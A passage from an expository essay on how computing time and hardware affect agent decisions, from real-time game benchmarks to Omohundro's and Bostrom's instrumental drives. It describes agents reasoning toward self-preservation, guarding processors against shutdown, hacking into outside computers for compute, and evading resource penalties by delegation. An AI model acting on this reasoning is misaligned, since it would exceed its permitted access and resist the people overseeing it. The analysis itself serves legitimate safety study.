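where p is the probability of the likeliest next state in the environment's least predictable situation. In a fully predictable environment p is 1 and delay costs nothing, because a network can learn to act for the state that will hold when its action arrives. With p at 0.99 and k at 30, the expression comes to 0.26.

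Riemer and colleagues tested the method with networks of up to a billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In Tetris, networks with a million or more parameters did no better than random play when they ran as a single process, while staggered copies kept scoring well at far larger sizes. In two Atari games, the results depended on how predictable the game was. Staggered agents beat human players at Krull despite substantial delay, but they could not sustain human-level play at Boxing, where the opponent moves erratically.

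The number of processors required rises in proportion to the time the network takes. Riemer and colleagues gave each copy its own processor core and did not account for the competition for memory that would arise on shared hardware. Their result implies that extra processors shorten the interval between a slow agent's actions, but only a faster processor or a smaller network makes the observation behind each action more recent. *Microsecond-Latency Feedback at a Particle Accelerator by Online Reinforcement Learning on Hardware* (2024) remarks that designers can sometimes meet a real-time constraint by giving the agent enough computing power. In an unpredictable environment, that power has to make each decision faster, not just allow more decisions at once.

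### Fast and shallow against slow and deep

Language models that reason before they act often take more than ten seconds to choose an action. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) examines how many of these models' failures in moving environments come from slowness and how many from lack of skill. It introduces 100 small visual games, such as one in which the player enters a code on a keyboard that keeps rotating, and compares results when the same games run live, slowed down and paused while the model reasons. At its highest reasoning effort in the tests, GPT-6 Astra passed 9 per cent of the games live, 17 per cent at a quarter of normal speed, 48 per cent at a sixteenth, 57 per cent at a sixty-fourth, and 75 per cent when the games were paused during its reasoning.

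Aggarwal and Welleck also ran Astra at low effort, and it passed 8 per cent of the games when they ran live and 58 per cent when they paused while it reasoned. Longer reasoning therefore raised the pass rate by 17 percentage points in the paused games and by one point in the live ones. One of the researchers tried 20 of the games without having seen them before and passed nine.

The problem also occurs outside games. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, tested models as assistants on a simulated smartphone whose clock runs while the model writes. One task is to message colleagues about a cab and order one if nobody answers within three minutes. GPT-5 at high effort had the best overall score, 42 per cent, but failed on the time-sensitive tasks.

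Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, compared a slow model with a fast one. GPT-6.1-sol reasons for about 19 seconds before each response, while Jev, which only scores a list of permitted actions, responds in about half a second. Both models played six types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris, from text descriptions, and earned up to 100 points for progress. When the games paused for each response, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 points and Jev averaged 13.51.

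Pan and colleagues distinguish a model's response time from what they call action age, the time from the observation to the moment the action takes effect. In one game of Snake, turning left was safe when the model saw the board, but the model took 824 milliseconds to respond and the snake moved every 667. So the snake moved down one square before it turned left, and the turn killed it.

Speed is not enough to win these games, however. The best of the 13 models without further help, StartLux 27B, took 0.82 seconds per response and averaged only 16.62. The fastest took a quarter of a second and averaged 7.42.

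Kang and colleagues found that each task had a best speed. In their version of the fighting game Street Fighter, a model with 3 billion parameters and a response time of 195 milliseconds had the highest rating. It beat a 7-billion-parameter model that took 354 milliseconds and a 1.5-billion-parameter model that took only 142 but chose badly. The game accepts about one action every 200 milliseconds, so responding any faster would have been useless. In the trading simulation, models with 14 billion parameters made money while the faster ones with 7 billion lost money, since acting first doesn't help a trader that misreads the market. The trading data cover two companies' shares on a single day, so the exact returns deserve little weight.

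The balance also depends on delays outside the model. *Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models of different sizes on text adventures with a time limit, and varied how long the game took to respond to each move. When the game responded at once, a model with 8 billion parameters beat one with 32 billion in Detective at time limits between 50 and 120 seconds. When each response took about 50 seconds, the larger model did best in all four games.

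Arithmetic explains the reversal. Suppose a small model needs one second to choose a move, a large one needs four, and the time limit is ten minutes. If the game responds instantly, the small model makes 600 moves and the large one 150. If each response takes 50 seconds, both make 11, and the large model's moves are better. Very small models did poorly at every setting because making more moves did not compensate for how bad their moves were.

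### Slow thought that does not hold up action

Several designs try to get the benefit of long reasoning without its delay. One is AgileThinker, an agent built by Wen and colleagues, in which one language model reasons at length about a plan while another chooses a move at every step. The fast model can read the slow one's unfinished reasoning, so it never has to wait for a complete plan.

They tested it in Snake, in a game of crossing a busy road (Freeway) and in a cooperative cooking game (Overcooked). To make the results independent of hardware, they let the game advance each time the agent had produced a fixed number of tokens. As the games got harder, the average score of the fast model alone fell from 0.89 to 0.15, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. As the allowance shrank from 32,000 tokens per step to 4,000, the slow model's score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 and AgileThinker's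 from 0.90 to 0.58. A further test used real time, with six minutes between steps:

| Agent | Score in Freeway | Score in Snake | Score in Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model alone | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Slow model alone | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Both together (AgileThinker) | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

AgileThinker runs two models at once, so some of its advantage may come from extra computation. Wen and colleagues also tried a remedy that needed less computation, cutting off the slow model's reasoning when its time ran out, but this scored 0.01 where the fast model scored 0.39. A reasoning model interrupted halfway usually hasn't produced a move yet, whereas the delivery planner is easy to manage because it has a usable answer at every moment.

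Pan and colleagues moved the slow thinking to the time between games, when GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures, tried other moves from saved positions with the clock stopped, and wrote short instructions for Jev. One instruction was to release the jump button in Mario before jumping again. After two rounds of this, Jev's average score rose from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six types of game. The same instructions raised the smaller StartLux model's average from 12.22 to 25.05. When GPT-6.1-sol wrote instructions from the record of failures alone, without trying out moves, Jev's score fell slightly.

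The model fees for the whole process came to about $24. As with a rewrite of the delivery planner's code, the agent does the slow thinking once and benefits in every later game. The method requires a world that somebody can stop, save and replay, so it would not work on a road or in a hospital ward.

When Aggarwal and Welleck allowed Astra to run code, it developed a similar division of labour by itself, writing scripts that monitored the screen and acted between its responses. For the rotating keyboard, its script found each key by matching images and clicked it within 200 milliseconds. Astra's pass rate on the live games rose from 9 to 31 per cent, while its pass rate on versions that didn't require quick reactions rose by only 8 points. Its live pass rate was still far below the 75 per cent it reached when the games paused between its actions, partly because it is hard to write a script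 without knowing in advance what it should detect.

### Tuning for delay and reasoning about it

Researchers tuned most of these systems to suit their environments, which does not require the agent to represent that its thinking takes time. Kang and colleagues sped up their models by storing some of the parameters less precisely, and searched for the setting that worked best on each task. The best trading model used the lowest precision in a fifth of its layers, and the best fighting model in three tenths. Wen and colleagues likewise chose how many tokens AgileThinker's fast model could use at each step. About 5,000 worked best in Freeway and about 2,000 in the other two games.

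Suppose an engineer has set the delivery planner to start every new route 160 metres ahead of the van, because the van travels that far during the 16 seconds that planning takes. If the office moves the program to a machine half as fast, planning takes 32 seconds, the van travels 320 metres in that time, and every route starts in the wrong place. A planner that predicts its own running time would move the starting point without the engineer's help, or switch to a quicker, rougher method of planning.

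Astra's scripts are an ambiguous case. The model chose to write them, but a script that clicks moving keys would help almost any player, so the choice doesn't show that Astra had estimated how slow it was.

Ma and colleagues tested for something closer to such an estimate by giving models a time limit and a timer to consult while reasoning. When the limit was three quarters of a model's usual time, GPT-5.1 checked the timer on 8 per cent of a set of mathematics problems and finished 34 per cent of the set on time. DeepSeek-V3.2 checked it on every problem and finished 75 per cent on time.

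They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to plan using clock time. During training, they multiplied its reported thinking time by a varying factor to imitate faster and slower machines, so the model could not succeed by memorising how many words fit into a minute. On harder competition problems with the same tight limit, it finished 53 per cent of them on time, compared with 30 to 33 per cent for the other models.

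This model accounts for its own delay, but it learned to do so only for fixed deadlines. Its training gave no reward for late answers and a bonus for correct ones that used more of the available time. That suits a planner that loses nothing by thinking longer, as long as it finishes before the gate closes. If the parcels also lose 2 units of value each second and the gate closes after 30 seconds, the planner should send out the vans after 16.1 seconds, but the bonus encourages it to use all 30.

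Lin's formal model has room for every kind of delay, because the agent's own thinking is part of the state. A state is a pair (s, χ), where s is the situation in the world and χ is the exact condition of the planning program, including everything in its memory. At each step the agent either acts on its current plan, which changes s and leaves χ as it was, or thinks, which changes both:

P(s′, χ′ | s, χ, think) = T(s, think, s′) · T_B(χ, χ′)

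T gives the probability of each change in the world while the agent thinks, and T_B describes how the planning program B advances by one instruction. For a robot on firm ground, the world may not change during that step. A drone must use power to hold its position against gravity, and a swimmer may drift with the tide. An agent that solves this problem weighs deadlines, decay and stale plans together, since they all depend on how s changes while χ changes. It can decide how many instructions to run before it acts, but each takes one time step, and no action in the model makes the program run faster.

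## What faster and larger hardware is worth to the agent

Unlike the agent in Lin's model, the delivery planner can make its program run faster by renting a better computer. Whether the rental is worthwhile depends on its price and on how much it would improve the planner's results.

### The resource-utility curve

In 2011 and 2012, Omohundro developed a general way to work out what computing hardware is worth to an agent. He imagines a fully rational designer who has to build an agent with limited compute, and he calls the result a rationally shaped system. The designer can be an engineer, but Omohundro also applies the model to evolution, which shapes animals to survive and reproduce, and to an AI system that redesigns itself.

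The agent in this model has a limited number of internal states. An observation S moves it from its present state x to a new state T(S, x), and in each state it takes the action A(x). Write C(r) for the set of agents that the designer could build with an amount of compute r. The resource-utility curve is then

U(r) = the highest expected utility of any agent (A, T) in C(r)

For a fixed r, this is close to Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality, which means running the best program for a given machine. Omohundro also varies r and describes how the best agent changes.

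With almost no compute, the best agent takes the same action whatever it observes. This works perfectly in some worlds, such as a line with a reward at the left end and a punishment at the right. With a little more compute, an agent can respond directly to its observations, which is enough on a flat grid with a reward at the centre if it can sense which side of the centre it is on. With more compute again, an agent can do simple learning, such as trying two levers with unknown payoffs for a while and then keeping to the better one. As compute increases further, agents build models of their environment and deliberate, then reason about their own reasoning, and finally model and redesign every part of themselves.

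The benefit of more compute levels off once the agent can work out the exact best action, which usually takes an impractical amount of compute. A direct calculation over N time steps, with p possible observations and q possible actions at each, takes a number of operations proportional to N · pᴺ · qᴺ. If all three numbers are 10, that is 10²¹ operations, and an eleventh time step makes it 110 times as large.

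According to Omohundro, the curve never falls, because a designer with more compute can always leave the extra unused. This holds for the best agent at each level of compute, but not for every program. A language model that abandons correct answers when it reasons for too long does worse with more compute, until somebody trains it to stop sooner. Omohundro adds that the curve is usually concave, so each unit of compute adds less than the one before. The first units let an agent capture the broad structure of its environment, and later ones only refine its behaviour.

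A designer who has to pay for compute should therefore keep adding it until the next unit would add only as much utility as the designer gives up to get it. Omohundro uses this rule to explain why insects persist alongside mammals. In a simple enough niche, a larger brain benefits an animal less than what the animal gives up to have it.

### Renting a faster machine

The delivery planner's curve has this shape when each second of delay costs 2. At processor speed s, the best planning time and the resulting net value are

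t* = (10/s) · ln(10s/c)

V = 100 − (10c/s) · (1 + ln(10s/c))

The table counts as one operation whatever the office machine, at speed 1, does in a second.

| Speed | Planning time in seconds | Operations | Plan quality | Loss from delay | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 80.0 | 32.2 | 47.8 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 23.0 | 90.0 | 23.0 | 67.0 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 30.0 | 95.0 | 15.0 | 80.0 |
| 8 | 4.6 | 36.9 | 97.5 | 9.2 | 88.3 |

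The planner uses a faster machine partly to send out the vans sooner and partly to plan more thoroughly. Between speed 1 and speed 8, its planning time falls by more than two thirds while the number of operations more than doubles. The first doubling of speed adds 19.2 to the net value, the second 13.0 and the third 8.3. Even an infinitely fast computer could add at most 52.2 to the office machine's net value, because no route has a quality above 100.

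The slope of the curve is ct*/s, the loss from delay divided by the speed. A processor that is 1 per cent faster completes the same plan in 1 per cent less time, so it reduces the loss from delay by about 1 per cent. This saving is 0.32 at speed 1 and 0.09 at speed 8. Extra speed is therefore worth most when the cost of delay is moderate. If waiting costs nothing and there is no deadline, a slow machine eventually finds the same route. If waiting costs 12 a second, the planner at speed 1 sends out the vans immediately, and a slightly faster machine would make no difference.

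Suppose the rent is 3 units of value per round for each unit of speed. After rent, the four machines in the table leave 44.8, 61.0, 68.0 and 64.3, so the planner should take the one at speed 4. Moving up to speed 8 would add 8.3 in value and 12 in rent. If the planner could rent any speed, it would choose about 4.6, where the slope of the curve equals the rent of 3.

Installing a new machine may also delay the work. Going from speed 1 to speed 2 adds 19.2 to the value of a round, and the parcels lose 2 in value each second, so for a single round the upgrade is worth waiting for only if installation takes less than 9.6 seconds. If the planner has a hundred rounds ahead and the installation delays only the first, the upgrade is worth waiting up to 958 seconds for, or about 16 minutes.

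In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report on whether AI systems could keep improving themselves, Yudkowsky (2013) makes the same point about scale. A $1 million innovation that improves all of a company's processes by 1 per cent is a terrible investment for a $10 million company and a great one for a $1 billion company. Yudkowsky also expects an AI system to spread onto existing computers before waiting for a new generation of chips, because chip factories repay an investment slowly.

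### Exceptions to diminishing returns

The planner's formula does not follow Omohundro's usual pattern when the penalty for delay is high. At a penalty of 12 per second, planning on the office machine is not worthwhile. At speed 2, the planner thinks for 2.6 seconds and gains 9.4. Doubling the speed to 4 adds 24.5, and doubling it again to 8 adds 22.7. The gain is zero until the speed passes 1.2, then rises increasingly fast up to a speed of about 2, and more slowly after that.

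An agent that makes many decisions can partly avoid such a threshold. If the planner can afford an average of one extra unit of speed per round, it could run every round at speed 2 and gain 9.4 each time. For the same rent, it could run every third round at speed 4 and send out the vans immediately in the others, gaining an average of 11.3 per round.

Anyone can measure what extra compute is worth to a chess program by running the same program with more or less of it and comparing the results. In 2021, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reported an experiment in which Stockfish 8 played against versions of itself with less time, through twelve successive halvings. A halving lowered the program's rating by 14 points at the top of the time range and by 335 at the bottom. On this scale, a player with a 400-point lead can expect to score ten times as much as the opponent. The right-hand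 column below applies that formula to an opponent rated 3000.

| Positions searched per move | Rating | Expected score against the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 | 1903 | 0.2% |
| 8,500 | 2238 | 1.2% |
| 17,100 | 2439 | 3.8% |
| 34,100 | 2716 | 16.3% |
| 136,500 | 2977 | 46.7% |
| 1,092,300 | 3205 | 76.5% |
| 17,476,400 | 3302 | 85.0% |

Apart from some noise, the rating curve is concave throughout, but the score curve is not. Going from 4,300 positions to 8,500 adds 335 rating points but only one percentage point of expected score, because the program still loses nearly every game. Going from 17,100 to 34,100 adds 12.5 percentage points, about three times as much per extra position searched. Returns diminish after that. The first few doublings would therefore be worth buying for a program that values its rating, but not for one that values beating this opponent.

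The point at which returns flatten also depends on the program. In the Stockfish experiment, a doubling added less than 70 points beyond about 1 million positions per move. In a similar experiment with Houdini 3, a program from 2013, the gain fell below 70 points only beyond about 4 million.

Yudkowsky considers the more pessimistic view that most interesting problems require exponentially more compute for each equal step in performance. If so, a system that put its gains into further improvement would soon stall. He points out that human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees' brains, so evolution produced a large gain in ability without a hundredfold increase in size. But evolution was also improving how the brain worked, and he accepts that the comparison is very weak evidence about the value of size alone.

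He also thinks compute could have its own threshold. A pile of uranium becomes self-sustaining when enough identical bricks are added, and extra hardware might similarly take a self-improving system past the point where its improvements build on one another. He sees almost no way to estimate how likely this is.

### More processors, more memory and slow loaders

Extra processors are worth less to the planner than extra speed. If only half of the planning work can run in parallel, a second processor makes planning 1.33 times as fast and adds 8.7 to the value of a round, while replacing the original with a processor twice as fast adds 19.2. Renting any number of further processors could add at most another 10.4, because planning would still be less than twice as fast as with one processor.

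Chess search is easier to run in parallel. *Useful data*, a collection of measurements on Stockfish, reports that running on eight threads raised the program's rating by 179 points, while giving a single thread eight times as long raised it by 218. In much faster games, the gain from eight threads was about the same share, 83 per cent, of the gain from the extra time.

Yudkowsky expects AI systems to combine their thinking more efficiently than people do, because they could copy a skill from one to another, whereas each person has to learn it from scratch. He cites as evidence a 1999 internet chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who chose their moves by vote. He concedes that this evidence is weaker than it looks because Kasparov was reading the team's discussions.

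Extra memory also quickly loses its value in the Stockfish measurements. The program stores the results of earlier calculations in a table to avoid repeating them. In games of about a minute per player, *Useful data* reports no measurable loss when this table shrinks from 64 megabytes to 16, and a loss of 48 points when it shrinks to 1. In games four times as long, the program was 95 points weaker with a 1-megabyte table than with a 256-megabyte one, since a longer search produces more results worth keeping. An agent that gets more running time may therefore need more memory to use it well.

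Faster hardware is worth less when the agent also has to wait for something other than its own thinking. Suppose the depot's staff need 10 seconds to load the vans, regardless of the planner's speed. At speed 4, the best time to send the vans out would be after 7.5 seconds, but they aren't loaded yet, so the planner uses the full 10 seconds and achieves a net value of 78.2. At speed 8 it achieves 80.0. The upgrade therefore adds 1.8, compared with 8.3 if there were no loading delay.

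Science has similar bottlenecks. Yudkowsky remarks that astronomers who thought twice as fast would gain little, because they would still have to wait for telescope time. But many laboratories close overnight, which suggests that their work depends more on researchers' thinking time than on the instruments. Yudkowsky also expects a rational agent to shift its investment towards whatever limits its progress. At speed 8, the planner should stop renting faster computers and pay for faster loading, because cutting the loading time from 10 seconds to 8 would add 3.9.

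### The general case for acquiring compute

Omohundro argues that nearly all agents have a drive to acquire resources, for the same reason that the planner has to rent a computer. Computation and physical action need resources, so an agent with more resources can usually do more towards its goal. It also has a reason to acquire them early, because it can then use them for longer. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. If the robot learns that computers on the internet could run its programs, it has a reason to break into them, and its goal gives it no reason not to.

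Omohundro describes such drives as tendencies that arise "unless they are explicitly counteracted". In an article on the Self-Aware Systems website, he suggests that a designer might make an agent place a low value on using resources outside a fixed pool. For the planner, a penalty above 19.2 per round for using an outside machine would outweigh the benefit of doubling its speed. But the planner would still benefit from the extra speed, so it would have a reason to look for a way round the penalty, such as getting another program to plan on its behalf. Omohundro illustrates this risk with a robot that dislikes being within ten feet of a cash machine and so robs people from ten feet away.

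Bostrom covers the same topic under three convergent instrumental goals, each with limits that the word "drive" tends to hide. One is cognitive enhancement, based on the claim that better reasoning leads to better decisions. But an agent has no general reason to want an improvement that would not help it. If the traffic authority gave the planner excellent routes, for example, the planner would have little use for its own ability to find them. Intelligence also takes time, effort and storage, and an agent may prefer less of it when it requires too much of them. Bostrom thinks enhancement becomes very valuable in one case, when an agent has fairly unbounded goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence, an agent with abilities far beyond any human's, because it could then shape the whole future according to its preferences.

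Technological perfection means finding more efficient ways to turn inputs into results. One of Bostrom's examples is a software agent that seeks algorithms to make its mental functions run faster on its existing hardware. He weighs the benefit of a technology against what it takes to obtain it, learn to use it and fit it in with everything else. Even an agent without rivals might decline to develop a technology because it foresees no use for it, or because it discounts the future too heavily for the investment to seem worthwhile.

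The last of the three is resource acquisition. Bostrom argues that an agent with advanced technology might never have enough resources. A superintelligent agent that cares only about its home planet could still use resources from elsewhere to build computers that calculate better ways of running the planet. The benefit of additional resources would fall steeply, but so would the effort needed to obtain them, since one self-copying probe could give the agent access to most of the reachable universe. Even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep using compute to check that it has made 32, as long as it has no better use for the compute.

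This is Omohundro's rule with a marginal cost close to zero. The planner would also keep accepting faster machines indefinitely if they were free to rent. At any higher rent, it would stop at some point, and Bostrom says that agents without cheap means of expansion may not find it worth investing in more resources. The same may be true of latecomers if competitors have already taken the resources within reach.

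### Better code on the same machine

An agent can also speed up its thinking by improving its program. This is part of what Omohundro calls the efficiency drive, an agent's tendency to get more utility from the resources it already has.

Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, describes how a program can use more space to save time. The shortest version of a program is slow because it has to unpack itself before it runs. A longer version can treat common cases separately and store answers it needs often. At the extreme, the program is a table that lists the answer to every possible question. More space never makes the best program slower, but each addition usually saves less time than the last.

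When several programs share a machine, this leads to what he calls the resource balance principle. Suppose two programs share a memory of size M, and they take T₁(m) and T₂(M − m) seconds if the first receives m. The total time is shortest when

T₁′(m) = T₂′(M − m)

To minimize total running time, an agent should divide memory between two programs so that a little more would save each the same amount of time. If another megabyte would save the first program three seconds and the second only one, moving a megabyte from the second to the first saves about two seconds. Omohundro applies the principle to the number and type of processors, the amount of memory, network bandwidth and heat removal. By the same principle, an agent should divide its spending between hardware and code so that the last unit spent on each adds the same expected utility.

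Chess again shows how much computing power better code can replace. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) found that Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much compute to play as well as Stockfish 13 in fast games. Home computers became about eight times faster in the eight years between the two versions, and that speedup closed 30 to 50 per cent of the rating gap. In more recent measurements from *Useful data*, Stockfish 14 needed about 6 times as long as Stockfish 17 to match it in short games, and 16 times as long in games six times longer. People wrote these improvements, so the results show how much a rewrite can be worth but not whether a program could find it.

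Some changes to code have the same effect as a faster processor. Stockfish updates its evaluation of a position after each move instead of recalculating it from scratch. When testers switched this feature off, the program examined 46 per cent fewer positions per second and lost about 68 rating points.

Better code can lower or raise the value of faster hardware to an agent, depending on the cost per second. For the planner at a cost of 2 per second, a rewrite that doubles its effective speed lowers the value of a processor twice as fast from 19.2 to 13.0. At a cost of 12 per second, the same rewrite raises that value from 9.4 to 24.5, because without it the planner needs most of the extra speed just to reach the point where planning is worthwhile.

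Yudkowsky sees the second pattern in the evolution of the brain. If better neural algorithms had only replaced brain tissue, each improvement should have led to a smaller brain that did the same work with less energy. Instead, our ancestors' brains grew, and the human brain now uses about a fifth of the body's energy. He compares this to the Jevons paradox in economics, in which more efficient lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting in total. So an agent that has just improved its own code may have more reason to seek hardware than before.

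*Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious* (Steunebrink, Koutník and colleagues, 2013) describes a design for an AI system that can improve itself either by finding a better sequence of actions or by carrying out the same sequence faster. A person who has just learned to tie shoelaces may take ten seconds, and needs practice rather than more knowledge to get down to three. A computer can similarly speed up a program by compiling it (translating it into instructions that the processor runs directly) or by moving it to a faster processor. Steunebrink and colleagues insist on measuring time with an external clock, so that a faster processor counts as an improvement.

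Their system, AERA, stores its knowledge as small models of the form "A leads to B" and links them into chains to make predictions and plans. When a chain has proved useful and reliable, AERA can translate it into compiled code, attach that code to its own running program and move the original models to disk. This saves time and working memory but uses storage, which is usually the most plentiful of the three. Compiling also takes time, and AERA can't see inside the compiled code or easily revise it. If the code starts to give bad results, AERA has to bring back the original models. Steunebrink and colleagues therefore recommend compiling only skills that have proved reliable, and doing it when the machine is not at work. The delivery planner would do this at night, when even a long upgrade delays no parcels.

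They describe AERA as a working prototype but give no measurements of how much time it saves. They also propose giving the machine a separate motive to be efficient. The delivery planner wouldn't need one, because its goal of delivering the parcels already gives it a reason to compile its code.

### Giving capacity up

An agent can use the same calculation to decide whether to reduce its compute. Suppose the office computer costs 3 per round to keep and delay costs 12 per second. The planner then does no better with the computer than with a list of rough routes, so it should return the computer unless it expects the cost of delay to fall or can get a machine fast enough to be useful.

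Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock and then attaches itself permanently. It no longer needs to process much information, so it digests part of its own brain. In Omohundro's terms, the animal has moved to an environment where a much simpler kind of agent does almost as well, so some of its brain tissue is more useful as food.

An agent that may need its computing capacity later should count the cost of getting it back before giving it up. Suppose the planner has no deliveries for ten days and could save 3 a day, or 30 in total, by giving up its computer. If replacing the computer would delay the next round by more than 15 seconds, the delay would cost more than the planner had saved.

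### What the argument requires

None of these reasons applies to every agent that would benefit from a faster computer. They apply only if the agent's model of the world includes the effect of hardware on its choices. Suppose the planner knows that it can rent a machine for 3 per round, but its model assumes that a route appears the moment it starts to plan. The planner will then expect to lose 3 and gain nothing by renting, so it will decline, no matter how long the parcels actually wait.

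The agent must also be able to change its hardware or code, which Russell and Subramanian's agents cannot do. Omohundro points out that an agent barred from editing its own source code might still build a second system with the improved design, hire somebody to act for it, or run the better code as data inside the old program.

Finally, an upgrade is worth its cost only if the agent will use the extra compute enough afterward. An installation that takes 15 minutes while parcels wait costs the planner 1,800. Doubling its speed would bring in 958 if it has fifty rounds left before the office shuts it down tonight, and 1,916 if the office keeps it running for another fifty rounds tomorrow.

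## Why the agent protects its processors

The remaining rounds determine both how much an upgrade is worth to the planner and how much it should give up to keep its machine working.

### What the planner stands to lose

Suppose the planner runs on the office machine, at speed 1, and has a hundred rounds ahead. When each second of delay costs 2, planning makes a round worth 47.8 more than sending the vans out at once with the rough route. If the machine fails before the first round and nobody replaces it, the planner loses 4,780. A 1 per cent chance of this failure means an expected loss of 47.8, so the planner should pay up to 47.8 for something that removes the risk, such as a fireproof cabinet, and up to 23.9 for something that halves it.

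More generally, if a measure reduces the probability of losing the machine by Δp and the planner has N rounds left, the most it should pay is

Δp · N · (V₁ − V₀)

where V₁ is the net value of a round with the machine and V₀ the net value without it. Only future decisions count in this formula. A planner that has worked perfectly for ten years has no more reason to protect its processor than one that started this morning, if both have the same rounds ahead of them.

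At speed 8, a round is worth 88.3, so removing the same 1 per cent risk is worth up to 88.3, which makes a faster machine more valuable to guard. Guarding a machine also increases the value of upgrading it. Suppose any machine the planner uses has a 1 per cent chance of failing for good before each round. The planner can then expect to complete about 63 of its hundred rounds. Moving from speed 1 to speed 8 adds 40.5 per round, for a total of about 4,050 on a machine that never fails but about 2,540 on this one.

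Bostrom argues that an agent whose goal extends into the future will often be able to promote that goal later if it still exists. This gives the agent a reason to continue existing even if it places no value on survival for its own sake. Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers describe a different kind of agent, whose actions score higher the more likely they make its survival until the end of time. This agent would protect its processor even if it had nothing else left to do, whereas the delivery planner would have no reason to do so after its last round.

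### Backups and what the goal counts

Losing a machine matters less if another can take over. Suppose a second machine of the same speed holds a copy of the program, is certain to work and needs 15 seconds to start. If the original fails while the vans are waiting, the parcels lose 30 in value and planning then continues as before. The expected loss from a 1 per cent risk falls from 47.8 to 0.3, so the backup is worth 47.5 to the planner. Once the backup is in place, guarding the original is worth almost nothing. A slower backup helps less, because a planner at speed 8 that had to fall back on the office machine would still lose 40.5 per round.

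Omohundro includes backups in what he calls the redundancy drive, a tendency to store important information in several places and repeat important computations. His hardening drive is a tendency to build stronger physical structures, like the fireproof cabinet. The dispersion drive leads an agent to spread out, because most damaging events are local. Suppose half of the planner's 1 per cent risk comes from floods and both machines are in the depot office. The expected loss is then about 24 even with the backup, and moving the backup across town would remove nearly all of it.

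Other agents may also want the planner's machine. Omohundro therefore adds drives towards physical self-defence and computational security, which means keeping intruders out of the software. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) describes an experiment which suggests that losing some compute to a rival can lead to further losses. Two programs repeatedly played matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin and the other wins if they don't. Each program used a table to predict its opponent's choices, and its table grew when it won and shrank when it lost. The tables started at equal length, but under a wide range of settings one program eventually took all the capacity and the other never recovered. The contest became stable when the programs made more of their choices at random, which no amount of computing can predict.

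Omohundro points out that how much reason an agent has to protect itself depends on what counts toward its goal. A chess robot might value only games that the original program plays on the original hardware, in which case losing either would be a catastrophe. If games by its copies count too, the robot has a reason to make many copies and little reason to worry about losing a few. If good chess by anyone counts, it still has some reason to preserve itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to chess than of another system's. But if it became convinced that another system was equally committed and would use the resources better, it would sacrifice itself.

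The delivery planner's utility function counts the value of parcels when they arrive, whichever machine plans the route. If an engineer changes the function to count only rounds planned on the original machine, the backup becomes worthless to the planner, which should again give up as much as 47.8 in value to protect the original. Two programs that produce identical routes can therefore differ by a factor of about 160 in how much value they should give up to protect the same processor.

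Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion about software agents, which can easily move to other hardware or copy themselves exactly. Such an agent may have little reason to preserve any particular machine, but it has a strong reason to ensure that its future versions keep its goals. Omohundro likewise considers the utility function the most precious part of a system, and thinks it is especially vulnerable while the system modifies itself.

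### Destruction, slowdown, corruption and loss of access

A machine can also become less useful without being destroyed. The table gives the loss per round for a planner that runs at speed 1 and loses 2 for each second of delay.

| What happens to the machine | Loss per round | Protection that helps |
|---|---|---|
| It stops for good | 47.8 | A spare machine in another place |
| It runs at half speed | 24.5 | Better cooling, spare capacity, limits on other programs |
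| It produces useless routes and nobody notices | 80.0 | Tests and repeated calculations |
| It works, but the planner cannot use it | 47.8 | A second network connection, a longer rental contract, secure passwords |

The harm from a slowdown depends on how fast the machine was before. A planner that starts at speed 8 loses only 8.3 per round if its speed is halved. But slowing the office machine to a fifth of its normal speed is as bad as destroying it, because the route then improves no faster than the parcels lose value.

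A corrupted machine can be worse than a destroyed one. The vans would leave immediately with the rough route if the machine were dead, but when it produces nonsense they first wait 16.1 seconds for a route that is no better, which adds 32.2 to the loss. A fireproof cabinet does not prevent corruption, and a backup that copies the faulty data will have the same fault.

The harm from losing access depends on when it happens and how long it lasts. *Mortal Machines*, a 2025 workshop paper, discusses what mortality means for processes that people can copy, pause, reset or erase. An overnight pause does the delivery planner no harm, but a reset removes any useful information it has gathered since the last save. If it is erased, it loses every remaining round, unless somebody has kept a copy.

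### When the environment can change the agent's code

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied corruption in a series of formal models. In a 2013 MIRI interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau says that source code is even easier to tamper with than a human brain, and predicts that advanced AI systems will face a huge number of attempts to hack and modify them.

Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, let an agent modify its own code, which the environment could read but not change. They modelled the agent on AIXI, which cannot represent its own destruction. They devised the Simpleton Gambit to test whether such an agent would ever damage itself. In the gambit, the agent can get an extremely high reward by making itself unable to do anything afterwards except a default action.

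LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains that an agent that maximises utility accepts an offer that would leave it unable to act if the reward is larger than anything it could get otherwise. If it is wrong about the offer, it ends up with very little, because it can no longer act. For the delivery planner, a hundred rounds of planning are worth 4,780. It should accept an offer of 10,000 for its only processor if it thinks there is more than a 48 per cent chance that the offer is genuine.

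In a companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau let the environment change the code as well. At each step, the agent chooses an action and the program it wants to run next. The environment returns an observation and the program that will actually run, which may be different.

Their simplest agent is a survival agent, which scores 1 whenever its program is still the original and 0 otherwise. It can become too cautious. If it comes to think an action is likely enough to delete its program for one step, it never takes that action again, so it never finds out if the action later becomes harmless.

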